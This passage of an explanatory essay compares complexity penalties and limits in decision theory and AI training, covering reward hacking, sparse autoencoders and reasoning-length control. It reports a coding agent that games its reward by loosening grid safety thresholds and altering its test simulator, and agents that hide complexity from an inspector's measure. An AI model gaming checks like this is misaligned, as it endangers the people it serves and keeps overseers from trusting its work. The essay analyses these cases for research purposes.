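The proof works for any ordering of the theories, even a random one, as long as each theory has only finitely many ahead of it. The order affects how long the agent takes to learn. If the true theory is 20th on the list, she makes at most 19 mistakes. If it is trillionth, she may make nearly a trillion, though even that many don't affect a long-run average. So the theorem supports having some ranking of theories, but it doesn't show that counting states is a good way to rank them.

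No computable method of choosing theories predicts well against every process. Gilboa and Samuelson construct a process that computes the agent's prediction and does the opposite, so she is right at most half the time. They consider this far-fetched as a model of nature. But in a game such as matching pennies, an opponent has good reason to behave this way.

A strict tie-break can also fail when observations are noisy. Suppose each observation contradicts the true theory's prediction 10% of the time. The true theory soon stops fitting perfectly, but some complicated theory always does, so an agent who insists on the best fit will keep switching theories. Gilboa and Samuelson have her accept any theory that fits well enough and choose the simplest of those with a consistently good record. As her standard rises towards the fit of the true theory and she requires a longer record, her accuracy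 approaches 90%, the highest possible. Under slightly stronger assumptions, her accuracy also approaches 90% if she uses a small additive penalty for complexity and its weight falls towards zero, but at a weight of exactly zero it returns to 50%.

The equivalent for policies would be to choose the simplest one whose estimated payoff is close enough to the highest. But policies are harder to test than theories. Each new observation tests every theory, including those the agent isn't using, whereas a shopkeeper who always pays on time never learns what the wholesaler would do if he paid late.

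### When the good policy is complicated

The protection fails if the limit or penalty excludes the policy the agent needs. Suppose the opponent uses punish-first, so that the best one-state policy earns 2.5 and the best two-state policy earns 3. The agent's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. If it picks the policy with the highest estimate among the 26 with up to two states, its average payoff is at least 2.8, because its average loss from estimation errors is at most the average largest error, about 0.2. Limiting it to one state would avoid most of the selection error, but would reduce the best payoff available from 3 to 2.5.

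The problem is worse when the policy that exploits the proxy is the simple one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent can improve its score by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger them and altering the simulator. Loosening a threshold may take one line of code, while running a grid well takes many, so a preference for simple policies could favour the exploit.

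The proxy in this example leaves out something that matters, which is a different problem from noise. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) examines a model of such proxies by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Suppose that value is $x+y$ and the proxy is $x$ alone. The agent can reach any combination with $2^x+2^y\le 20$, where $x$ and $y$ can't be negative. It starts at $x=3$ and $y=3$, and the table shows what happens if it raises $x$ and lowers $y$ only when it has to.

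| $x$ (the proxy) | $y$ | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The last row is typical of the model. If the proxy ignores a feature and resources are limited, complete optimisation pushes that feature to its minimum. Neth argues that this is worse than doing nothing if no gain elsewhere could make up for losing some ignored feature entirely. The result also depends on the starting point, since the same optimisation raises the true value from 4 to 4.25 when it starts from $x=2$ and $y=2$.

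Stopping early would help here. Neth suggests stopping when things start to get worse, though he acknowledges that this can be hard to notice. A complexity limit would have the same effect only if policies that push $x$ above 4 need more states than other policies. That may be true when extreme results require elaborate plans, but the grid example shows that it isn't always true.

Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much a designer must communicate to make a proxy safe for a highly capable agent. Let $V^\dagger$ be the lowest acceptable expected value. Let $v$ be the expected value, plus half a standard deviation, of maximising the best objective that contains no information about the designer's wishes. Let $p$ be the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that the agent could bring about any one particular outcome. The proxy must then contain at least

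$$\frac{1}{p}\Big(V^\dagger\log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{v}+(1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-v}\Big)\ \text{bits}$$

of information about what the designer wants. With $V^\dagger=0.5$, $v=0.01$ and $p$ equal to one in a million, this is about 2.3 million bits. The proof assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Human values are less erratic than that, and a second theorem allows for groups of outcomes with the same value, but it still treats the groups as unrelated.

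They also prove that a limited agent can benefit from a much cruder proxy. The agent is penalized, as measured by KL divergence, for departing from a default that chooses evenly among the policies that would be best without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. If those policies sometimes differ in value, then for any positive number of bits, there is a proxy within that number of bits and a penalty strength at which the agent does better than the default. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find either one.

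Under the paper's conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe because it uses no information about the environment. But a short policy can still use such information if the agent chooses it after studying the environment. Choosing one of a thousand short policies can use about ten bits of this information.

### Which proxies can an agent safely optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), ask when improving a proxy can never make things worse. A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$, with later rewards discounted. Two reward functions are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

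$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

Two reward functions are unhackable on a set of policies if no switch from one policy in the set to another raises expected return under one function while lowering it under the other. A reward function is trivial if every policy in the set has the same expected return, and two reward functions are equivalent if they rank the policies identically.

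Suppose an agent makes one decision, with three options.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True reward** | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **Proxy reward** | 0 | 3 | 3 |

If the agent can't randomise, this pair is unhackable, because no option scores higher on the proxy than a truly better one. The pair becomes hackable if the agent can choose C with probability 90% and A with probability 10%. This policy earns 2.7 by either measure, while B earns 3 by the proxy but only 1 in truth.

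Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, any two non-trivial reward functions are hackable unless they are equivalent. The argument is easiest if the agent can pick a policy at random at the start and then stick to it. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable, some policy is best by both and another is worst by both. Mixtures of these two policies range from worst to best. Any other policy equals one mixture by true reward and one by the proxy. If those mixtures differ, the two rewards disagree about whether the policy is better than a mixture halfway between them. Unhackable rewards cannot disagree in this way, so the two mixtures must be the same for every policy, which makes the rewards equivalent.

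Considering only policies that are nearly optimal, or nearly free of randomness, doesn't avoid the result. Finite sets do. For any true reward and any finite set of three or more policies in general position, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent. (The theorem as printed requires only two policies that behave differently. With two, a non-trivial proxy must either agree with a non-trivial true reward or reverse it.)

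This gives some support to limits on policies. There are finitely many machines with up to $k$ states if they don't randomise, so a limit guarantees that such proxies exist. Tightening the limit can't make an unhackable pair of rewards hackable, since it only removes policies that the two might rank differently. But the guarantee depends on the set of policies being finite, which has little to do with simplicity. In the finite environments that Skalse and colleagues study, the set of all deterministic policies is already finite, however complicated some of them are. And if machines can defect with any probability, the guarantee no longer holds, even for machines with a single state.

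The theorem also doesn't guarantee that our proxy is unhackable. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important, so it has only eight policies. A reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but a reward for cleaning the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

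Even an unhackable proxy can lead to a bad choice. In the table, the proxy ranks B and C equally, so an agent that maximises it may choose B and lose 2. If B is simpler, breaking ties by simplicity guarantees that mistake and makes the resulting ranking hackable.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it puts a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if no agent would ever find them. They still conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting either the available policies or the optimisation, unless we give up optimising rewards altogether.

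### Policies that only look simple

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* also reports a proof by Wang and Huang that an agent judged on a finite list of qualities will put too little effort into qualities that aren't on the list. A complexity measure usually covers very few qualities.

In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a limit of nine states kept a player from cooperating with tit for tat nine times and then defecting. A player with a box of nine matches can do this within the limit. Each round, she removes a match and cooperates, or defects if the box is empty. Her total payoff is 31, the same as the ten-state machine's, and she doesn't have to remember anything. A measure that counts only her internal states gives her policy a complexity of one, but including the box brings the total back to ten. With such a box available, the limit no longer keeps two tit-for-tat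 players in equilibrium.

An agent can save memory this way without trying to. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) compares how much capacity agents need with and without visible traces of their own behaviour, such as the path they have taken. Leaving a visible path was enough to reduce the capacity they needed.

Whether the matches count as cheating depends on why we wanted a simple policy. If we wanted to spare the player's memory, they are an improvement, like the computer that kept track of events for Banovetz and Oprea's subjects. If we wanted an inspector to be able to understand the policy, they make things worse, because someone who reads the rule without seeing the box can't tell when the player will defect. We could count everything outside the player that she relies on, but it is hard to know where to stop. In Rubinstein's "free" service, a player keeps her place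 in a cycle by watching the opponent, so the opponent is also part of her memory.

A policy can also look short because of the language that describes it. Suppose a language has the word "coofect", meaning to cooperate until round 1,000 and defect afterwards, and "deferate", meaning the reverse. "Always coofect" is as short in this language as "always cooperate" is in English, while permanent cooperation becomes "coofect until round 1,000, then deferate". The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this problem for induction with the invented colour "grue", which applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things otherwise. Neth compares it to choosing a utility function, since decision theory doesn't specify which one to use, just as inductive logic doesn't specify which words to start from.

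A policy's length can differ between two computer languages by at most roughly the length of a program that translates between them. Gilboa and Samuelson cite this bound as a reason not to worry much about the choice of language. The bound is less reassuring when policies have a length limit, because if the translation program has 10,000 symbols and the limit is 100, a policy can pass easily in one language and fail badly in the other. A designer can reduce the problem by fixing the language before anyone proposes a policy and by counting the definition of any new word towards the policy's length.

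### Hiding complexity under a price and under a limit

Suppose the best policy has 12 states and earns 10, and the best policy with up to 8 states earns 6. The agent can hide all but one of its states from the measure by keeping notes, which lowers its payoff by 0.3 per hidden state. With a penalty of 0.5 per measured state, hiding a state gives the agent a net gain of 0.2, so it hides 11 of the 12. With a limit of 12 states instead, it hides none, because it gains nothing by being further below the limit.

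With a limit of 8, however, the agent gives up 1.2 in total to hide 4 states and ends up with 8.8. It would have given up as much as 4 to get under the limit, or 1 per state, which is twice the most that hiding a state could save it under a penalty of 0.5 per state. This difference grows with the stakes. If all the payoffs were ten times as high, the agent would give up as much as 40 to get under the limit. Under the fixed penalty, hiding a state would still save at most 0.5, although the penalty would then hardly affect which policy the agent chose.

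A penalty on complexity gives the agent a small incentive to game the complexity measure for every policy, while a limit gives it a large incentive to do so for policies just above the limit. The limit seems safer if most good policies are well below it, and the penalty seems safer if many are just above it. A tie-break creates the weakest incentive, since the agent will hide a state only if doing so doesn't reduce its payoff.

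A flawed measure of complexity causes trouble under a complexity limit even if nobody games it. Suppose a designer searches thousands of policies for the highest payoff among those with a measured complexity of at most 8 states. If more complex policies tend to earn more, the winner is likely to be more complex than measured. This is the selection error from the start of the section, but now complexity is mismeasured as well as payoff.

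Using several measures makes gaming harder. A designer could set separate limits on internal states, external notes and length in a fixed language. The matchbox would exceed a low enough limit on notes, and "always coofect" would lose its advantage once the language was fixed. But Neth warns that a set of proxies can still all miss the same feature. "Ask my brother-in-law and do what he says" would pass all three tests, because it has one state, needs no notes and is short in any reasonable language.

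## Penalties and limits in the training of AI systems

Developers of AI systems also choose between penalties and limits when they want a model to be simple in some respect. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input, to improve a score called the training objective. A developer can subtract a penalty for complexity from that score, or leave the score unchanged and impose a limit separately, for example by setting most of the weights to zero after every training step.

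A penalty in the training objective doesn't necessarily make the trained model prefer simplicity, just as the complexity penalty in DiGiovanni and colleagues' simulations didn't make the surviving players prefer it. Experiments on trained models usually measure what their policies do, not what the models value.

### Counting active features

A language model internally represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that is trained to rebuild each list from a few entries in a large dictionary of features, such as "this text is in French". It gives every feature a strength, which is usually zero. Researchers want accurate reconstructions with few nonzero strengths.

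The number of active features is hard to train on directly. A slight change in a feature's strength usually leaves the count the same, so the count doesn't indicate which way to adjust the weights. Researchers therefore often use an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the strengths. If $x$ is the original list, $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction and $z_i$ the strength of feature $i$, training minimises

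$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i .$$

Suppose the features don't overlap and one has a true strength of $a$. Its part of the objective is $(a-z)^2+\lambda z$, which is lowest at $z=a-\lambda/2$, or at zero if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. The penalty removes weak features, as intended, but it also subtracts $\lambda/2$ from the strength of every feature that remains. The table shows this for three features.

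| Method | True strength 1 | True strength 0.5 | True strength 0.1 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty with $\lambda=0.4$ | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Keep the two largest | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Penalty of 0.04 per active feature | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.01 |

Training can also reduce an L1 penalty without removing any features. If it halves every strength and doubles the corresponding dictionary entries, the reconstruction is the same but the penalty is half as large. Developers have to keep the size of the dictionary entries constant to prevent this.

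In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the penalty with TopK, a limit that keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. The training objective then needs to measure only the reconstruction error. On activations from GPT-2 small, an early language model, TopK gave more accurate reconstructions than the L1 penalty at the same number of active features, and its advantage grew with the size of the autoencoder.

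*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeats Gao and colleagues' test for shrinkage, which keeps each autoencoder's choice of active features and refits only their strengths. Refitting raised the L1 autoencoder's strengths by nearly a quarter on average and closed 91% of its reconstruction gap. It didn't change the average strength in the TopK autoencoder. Anyone who ranks features by strength, or sets an alarm at a certain strength, should therefore expect the L1 values to be too low.

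These results don't show that limits are better than penalties in general. TopK limits the number of active features, while an L1 penalty depends on their total strength, so the two methods differ in what they measure as well as in whether they limit or penalize it. The last row of the table shows that a penalty on the number of active features, if we could train with one, wouldn't shrink anything.

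One problem with TopK is that it allows the same number of features for every input, however complicated. Another is that some features stop activating altogether. This happened to as many as 90% of features when Gao and colleagues took no countermeasures, and to 7% in their largest autoencoder when they did. They also point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time, because it could have a separate entry for every possible list of activations. That dictionary would explain nothing, even though it would meet the strictest possible limit.

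### Models with few connections

A limit can also apply to the language model itself. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. They tightened the limit gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

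To test whether this made the models easier to understand, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string of text should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its error below a fixed level, and the part that remained was the circuit for that task. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

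The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One part detects the opening mark and another records which kind it is, and the model then copies that kind to the end. Gao and colleagues also studied a circuit that measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging over the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did. Long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability, which is good evidence that they had understood a real mechanism.

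Simplifying a model by setting more of its weights to zero makes it worse at predicting code if the total number of weights stays the same. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights is both more capable and easier to interpret, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

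They describe circuit size as only a proxy for interpretability, so they also examined three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose circuits that looked simple, so most others are probably harder to understand. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted on their own, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

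The number of nonzero weights is an incomplete measure of complexity too, because it leaves out where those weights are. Recording their positions takes about 4.7 bits per nonzero weight if one weight in ten is nonzero, and about 11.4 bits if one in a thousand is. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights can therefore store more information in their arrangement, which may partly explain why it performs better.

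This work mainly compares sparse models with dense ones, so it shows the benefits and drawbacks of a limit, but not whether a penalty would do better. Gao and colleagues did use a penalty to find the circuits, by minimising a weighted sum of task error and circuit size. But they defined a circuit by a limit on error, and after the search they adjusted its size until it just met that limit.

### Asking a model to think for a set length

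Experiments on the length of reasoning compare penalties and limits more directly. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers measure its length in tokens (words or pieces of words). The number of tokens measures the work of answering one question, not the length of the policy's description, since even a model with billions of weights can give very short answers.

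Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to follow instructions such as "Think for 1,024 tokens." (The model's name, L1, has nothing to do with the L1 penalty.) If the instruction asks for $n^*$ tokens and the model writes $n$, the reward in the first version is

$$\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]-\alpha\,|n^*-n|,$$

where the first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With their value of $\alpha=0.0003$, missing the requested length by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3. In the second version, $n^*$ is a maximum, and the reward for a correct answer is

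$$0.5+\alpha(n^*-n),$$

cut off at 0 and 1. A wrong answer gets 0 whatever its length. For the user, this version sets a budget, but in training it is a price on length.

Although the second version counts length only among correct answers, as a tie-break would, the model can still gain by giving up accuracy for brevity because training rewards the average over many answers. Suppose $\alpha$ is again 0.0003. A policy that is right 95% of the time and always uses the whole budget has an average reward of 0.475, while one that is right 90% of the time and finishes 1,000 tokens early averages 0.72.

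On mathematics problems, the average length of the model's answers was within about 3% of the requested length. This average understates the typical error, because answers that are too long cancel out answers that are too short. The root-mean-square error, which avoids this cancellation, was about 18%. On other kinds of question, average lengths were off by 20–40%.

The exact-length version was about one percentage point less accurate than a similar model trained without length control, and the maximum-length version matched that model. With 512 or 1,024 tokens, both did 20 to 25 points better than S1, a method that cuts the reasoning off at the limit. S1 imposes its limit on a model that never trained under one, so the experiment shows the value of training for short answers, whether with a penalty or a limit.

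*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) supports this interpretation. Capping an unmodified model at 2,048 tokens cut its average accuracy from 62.4% to 31.9%, because 93% of its attempts hit the cap. Versions trained to reason efficiently used about as many tokens and stayed within 1.4 points of the original accuracy. As with the earlier player limited to one-state machines, a limit does less harm if it applies before the choice of policy than after it.

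### A budget against a penalty

*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared a budget with a penalty during training. In the budget version, the model had to solve three mathematics problems within a total of 5,120 tokens. Its reward depended on the share it got right and on the format of the answers, but not on length. A long solution to the first problem left fewer tokens for the other two.

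In the penalty version, Yang and colleagues subtracted the answer's length, as a fraction of the maximum, from the reward. They tried two settings, in which getting everything right was worth 2 or 5. In both, the model learned to write very short, useless answers, and its accuracy fell to zero. Training under the length budget was stable. They conclude that constraints are fundamentally better than penalties for controlling length.

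That conclusion is too strong. The length penalty was at most 1, so when full accuracy was worth 5, a full-length attempt scored better than an empty one if the model got more than a fifth of the problems right. If the model could do that, useless answers were not the best response to the penalty, and training failed to find a better one.

The penalty also applied to wrong answers, which may explain the failure. This kind of training samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a group consists of two wrong answers, with lengths of 20% and 80% of the maximum. They score −0.2 and −0.8, so training reinforces the shorter one. Under Aggarwal and Welleck's second reward, both would get 0 and training would reinforce neither.

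In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) also found that the training process matters more than the form of the penalty. They gave no reward to any answer longer than 4,000 tokens. They call this a length penalty, but it works as a limit, because length doesn't affect the reward up to 4,000 tokens. With a standard training method, accuracy fell. At the start, the model earned no reward in any of 16 attempts at nearly half of the questions, mostly because its answers were too long, so it had little to learn from.

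Liu and colleagues fixed this with three changes. They rescaled rewards across a whole batch of questions instead of within each question, allowed larger updates for unlikely words such as "wait", and dropped questions on which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed. They then replaced the limit with three gradual length penalties, including the one from Aggarwal and Welleck's maximum-length version. All of them gave roughly the same trade-off between length and accuracy. The limit did make training faster, because the model could stop writing at 4,000 tokens.

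The table shows some of the results from both papers. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition, and the MATH tests are easier.

| Training | Model size | Test | Tokens before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget (Yang and colleagues) | 1.5 billion | AIME 2025 | 8,482 → 3,173 | 40.0% → 33.3% |
| | 1.5 billion | MATH-500 | 3,099 → 1,868 | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| | 4 billion | AIME 2025 | 20,773 → 17,498 | 70.0% → 83.3% |
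| | 4 billion | MATH-500 | 5,136 → 3,713 | 97.0% → 97.4% |
| Limit of 4,000 (Liu and colleagues) | 7 billion | AIME 2024 | 13,241 → 3,230 | 55.4% → 55.6% |
| | 7 billion | MATH | 3,999 → 1,634 | 93.6% → 94.2% |
| Limit of 6,000 (Liu and colleagues) | 8 billion | AIME 2024 | 9,899 → 3,867 | 66.4% → 63.5% |
| | 8 billion | MATH | 3,069 → 1,843 | 95.4% → 95.0% |

Yang and colleagues say their method maintains or improves accuracy, but their smaller model got worse on two of five tests. Differences on AIME are also easy to overinterpret. The 2025 test has only 30 problems, so the larger model's gain of 13.3 points is equivalent to four problems. Liu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model improved on all five of their tests. Their 8-billion-parameter model lost accuracy on two, which they attribute to training data that was too easy for it. They recovered most of the loss by combining its weights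 with those of the original model.

All of these models are small, and the tests are in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The results may not carry over to larger models or to tasks without clear answers.

### Setting the price, and what it applies to

A single penalty or limit may not suit every question. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) combines the two with a penalty that starts only after a certain number of tokens. In its 4-billion-parameter model, a threshold of 2,048 tokens raised accuracy by 2.5 points on questions where the model had previously used fewer than 512 tokens, but lowered it by 5.9 points on questions where it had used more than 2,048.

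Removing the penalty wasn't attractive either. Without it, accuracy on one test was 61.7%, compared with 52.9% at a threshold of 512. But about a third of the attempts without a penalty were unfinished when they reached the maximum of 4,096 tokens, compared with a tenth at a threshold of 3,072.

One response is to vary the price. *ALP*, a method described in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), penalises length more heavily on questions that the model usually gets right. Another is to set a limit on average length and let the training process find the price. *LACONIC* (2026) does this by maximising

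$$\text{reward}-\lambda\left(\frac{\text{length}}{B}-1\right),$$

where $B$ is the average number of tokens allowed. If $B$ is 2,000 and answers average 3,000, training raises $\lambda$. If they average 1,500, it lowers $\lambda$, though never below zero. This is the Lagrange multiplier from the theory of limits, and because the limit applies to the average, a hard problem can still take far more than 2,000 tokens.

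*Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) sets a minimum accuracy instead of a token limit, then looks for the smallest token budget that achieves it. This suits a developer who knows how accurate the model must be but not how many tokens that takes.

The result also depends on which parts of an answer the penalty applies to. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a penalty on the whole answer cut its length by more than 56% on average. A fixed penalty on every reasoning step severely reduced accuracy on AIME, probably because hard problems need many steps. The paper's own method distributes the penalty across the steps and shortened answers from 4,676 to 3,486 tokens with no loss of average accuracy.

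### When the penalty doesn't shorten the reasoning

A reward for short answers can make answers longer. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compares rewarding brevity only in correct answers with rewarding it in all answers. The model was less accurate and wrote more when wrong answers could also earn the reward. The paper's explanation is that a short wrong answer could then earn about as much as a long correct one, which weakened the pressure to shorten correct answers. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a penalty that covered wrong answers made the model write almost nothing. Applying a length incentive to wrong answers can therefore make a model write too much or too little, depending on the rest of the training process.

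A penalty can also appear to work during training but have no effect afterwards. *The Halt Vector* (2026) reports an attempt to give each problem its own length budget, based on how much reasoning the problem seemed to need. During training, shorter answers consistently scored better and the budgets fell by 30–60%, yet the finished model reasoned as long as the control. Across all versions, answers became at most 6% shorter, and a simple length penalty did better than every version with individual budgets.

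The paper attributes this to the reward being a single number for about 5,000 tokens of reasoning, which gives the model very little information about where it should have stopped. This failure differs from gaming the measure, because the number of tokens was a good measure of length but the penalty barely changed the policy. A developer who looked only at the training statistics would have concluded that the model had learned to be brief.

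### Staying close to a reference model

Another common penalty grows as a model moves further from an earlier version of itself, called the reference model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which they prefer. The language model is then trained to increase its score from the reward model minus a penalty proportional to its KL divergence from the reference model.

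The reward model is a proxy for what people want, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when training optimises it too far. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. When they optimised a language model against a proxy, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then often fell. Larger proxies and more data reduced the problem. Because the gold model is a stand-in for people, the results can't show exactly when human judges would start to disagree with a proxy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends testing finished systems with new human judgements as well as reward scores.

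Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) treated over-optimisation as a problem of limits. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version of their method with one reward model. The developer first trains without a KL penalty and notes the proxy score at which the gold score stops improving. She then trains a new model to stay as close as possible to the reference while reaching that proxy score. Closeness is now the objective and the proxy score is only a target, so training doesn't reward exceeding it. But she needs a trusted measure to find that target.

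In a simple case, a KL penalty, a KL limit and a reward target can all lead to the same policy. In the earlier example, two actions have rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference chooses each half the time. The agent chooses the better action with probability 0.731 whether it is given a penalty of 1 per unit of KL divergence, a limit of 0.111 on the divergence, or a target of 0.731 for the average reward.

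Like other penalties and limits, a KL penalty and a KL limit respond differently when the rewards change. If the better action's reward is 10 instead of 1, the agent with the penalty chooses it more than 99.99% of the time, while the agent with the limit still chooses it 73.1% of the time. A developer who switches to a reward model whose scores are further apart therefore unintentionally weakens a KL penalty, unless she also raises its coefficient. A KL limit avoids this problem, but it lets the policy move just as far from the reference policy whether or not the reward model is accurate enough to justify it.

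Developers can also use a penalty for one purpose and a limit for another. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) studies training that sets minimum scores for some preferences and uses a KL penalty to keep the model near the reference model. A minimum score suits a requirement such as safety, where a high helpfulness score shouldn't make up for a low safety score.

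As with the default policies discussed earlier, a model that stays close to a reference isn't necessarily simple, and the two aims can conflict. Yang and colleagues' objective includes a KL penalty for departing from the reference model. Their reference models reasoned at great length, so the penalty would have discouraged the shorter reasoning that the budget was meant to produce.

### Short reasoning and readable reasoning

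Shorter reasoning takes less time to read, but it may contain less of what a reader wants to check. Aggarwal and Welleck found that words associated with self-correction and verification were about twice as frequent in 4,096-token answers as in 512-token ones. In Liu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, the average number of reasoning steps on AIME fell from 461 to 118, and words such as "wait" and "however" fell from 207 to 51 per answer. Because accuracy hardly changed, much of the lost text was probably unnecessary for getting the answer, but it could still have helped someone find where an answer went wrong.

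A model's reasoning is useful to an inspector as evidence of how the model reached its answer. If a developer tries to keep the reasoning readable by adding an automated grader's score for it to the reward, the model is trained to write reasoning that scores well, which makes the reasoning weaker evidence. This is a reason to let graders see only the final answer during training, even if the reasoning is sometimes longer or harder to follow as a result.
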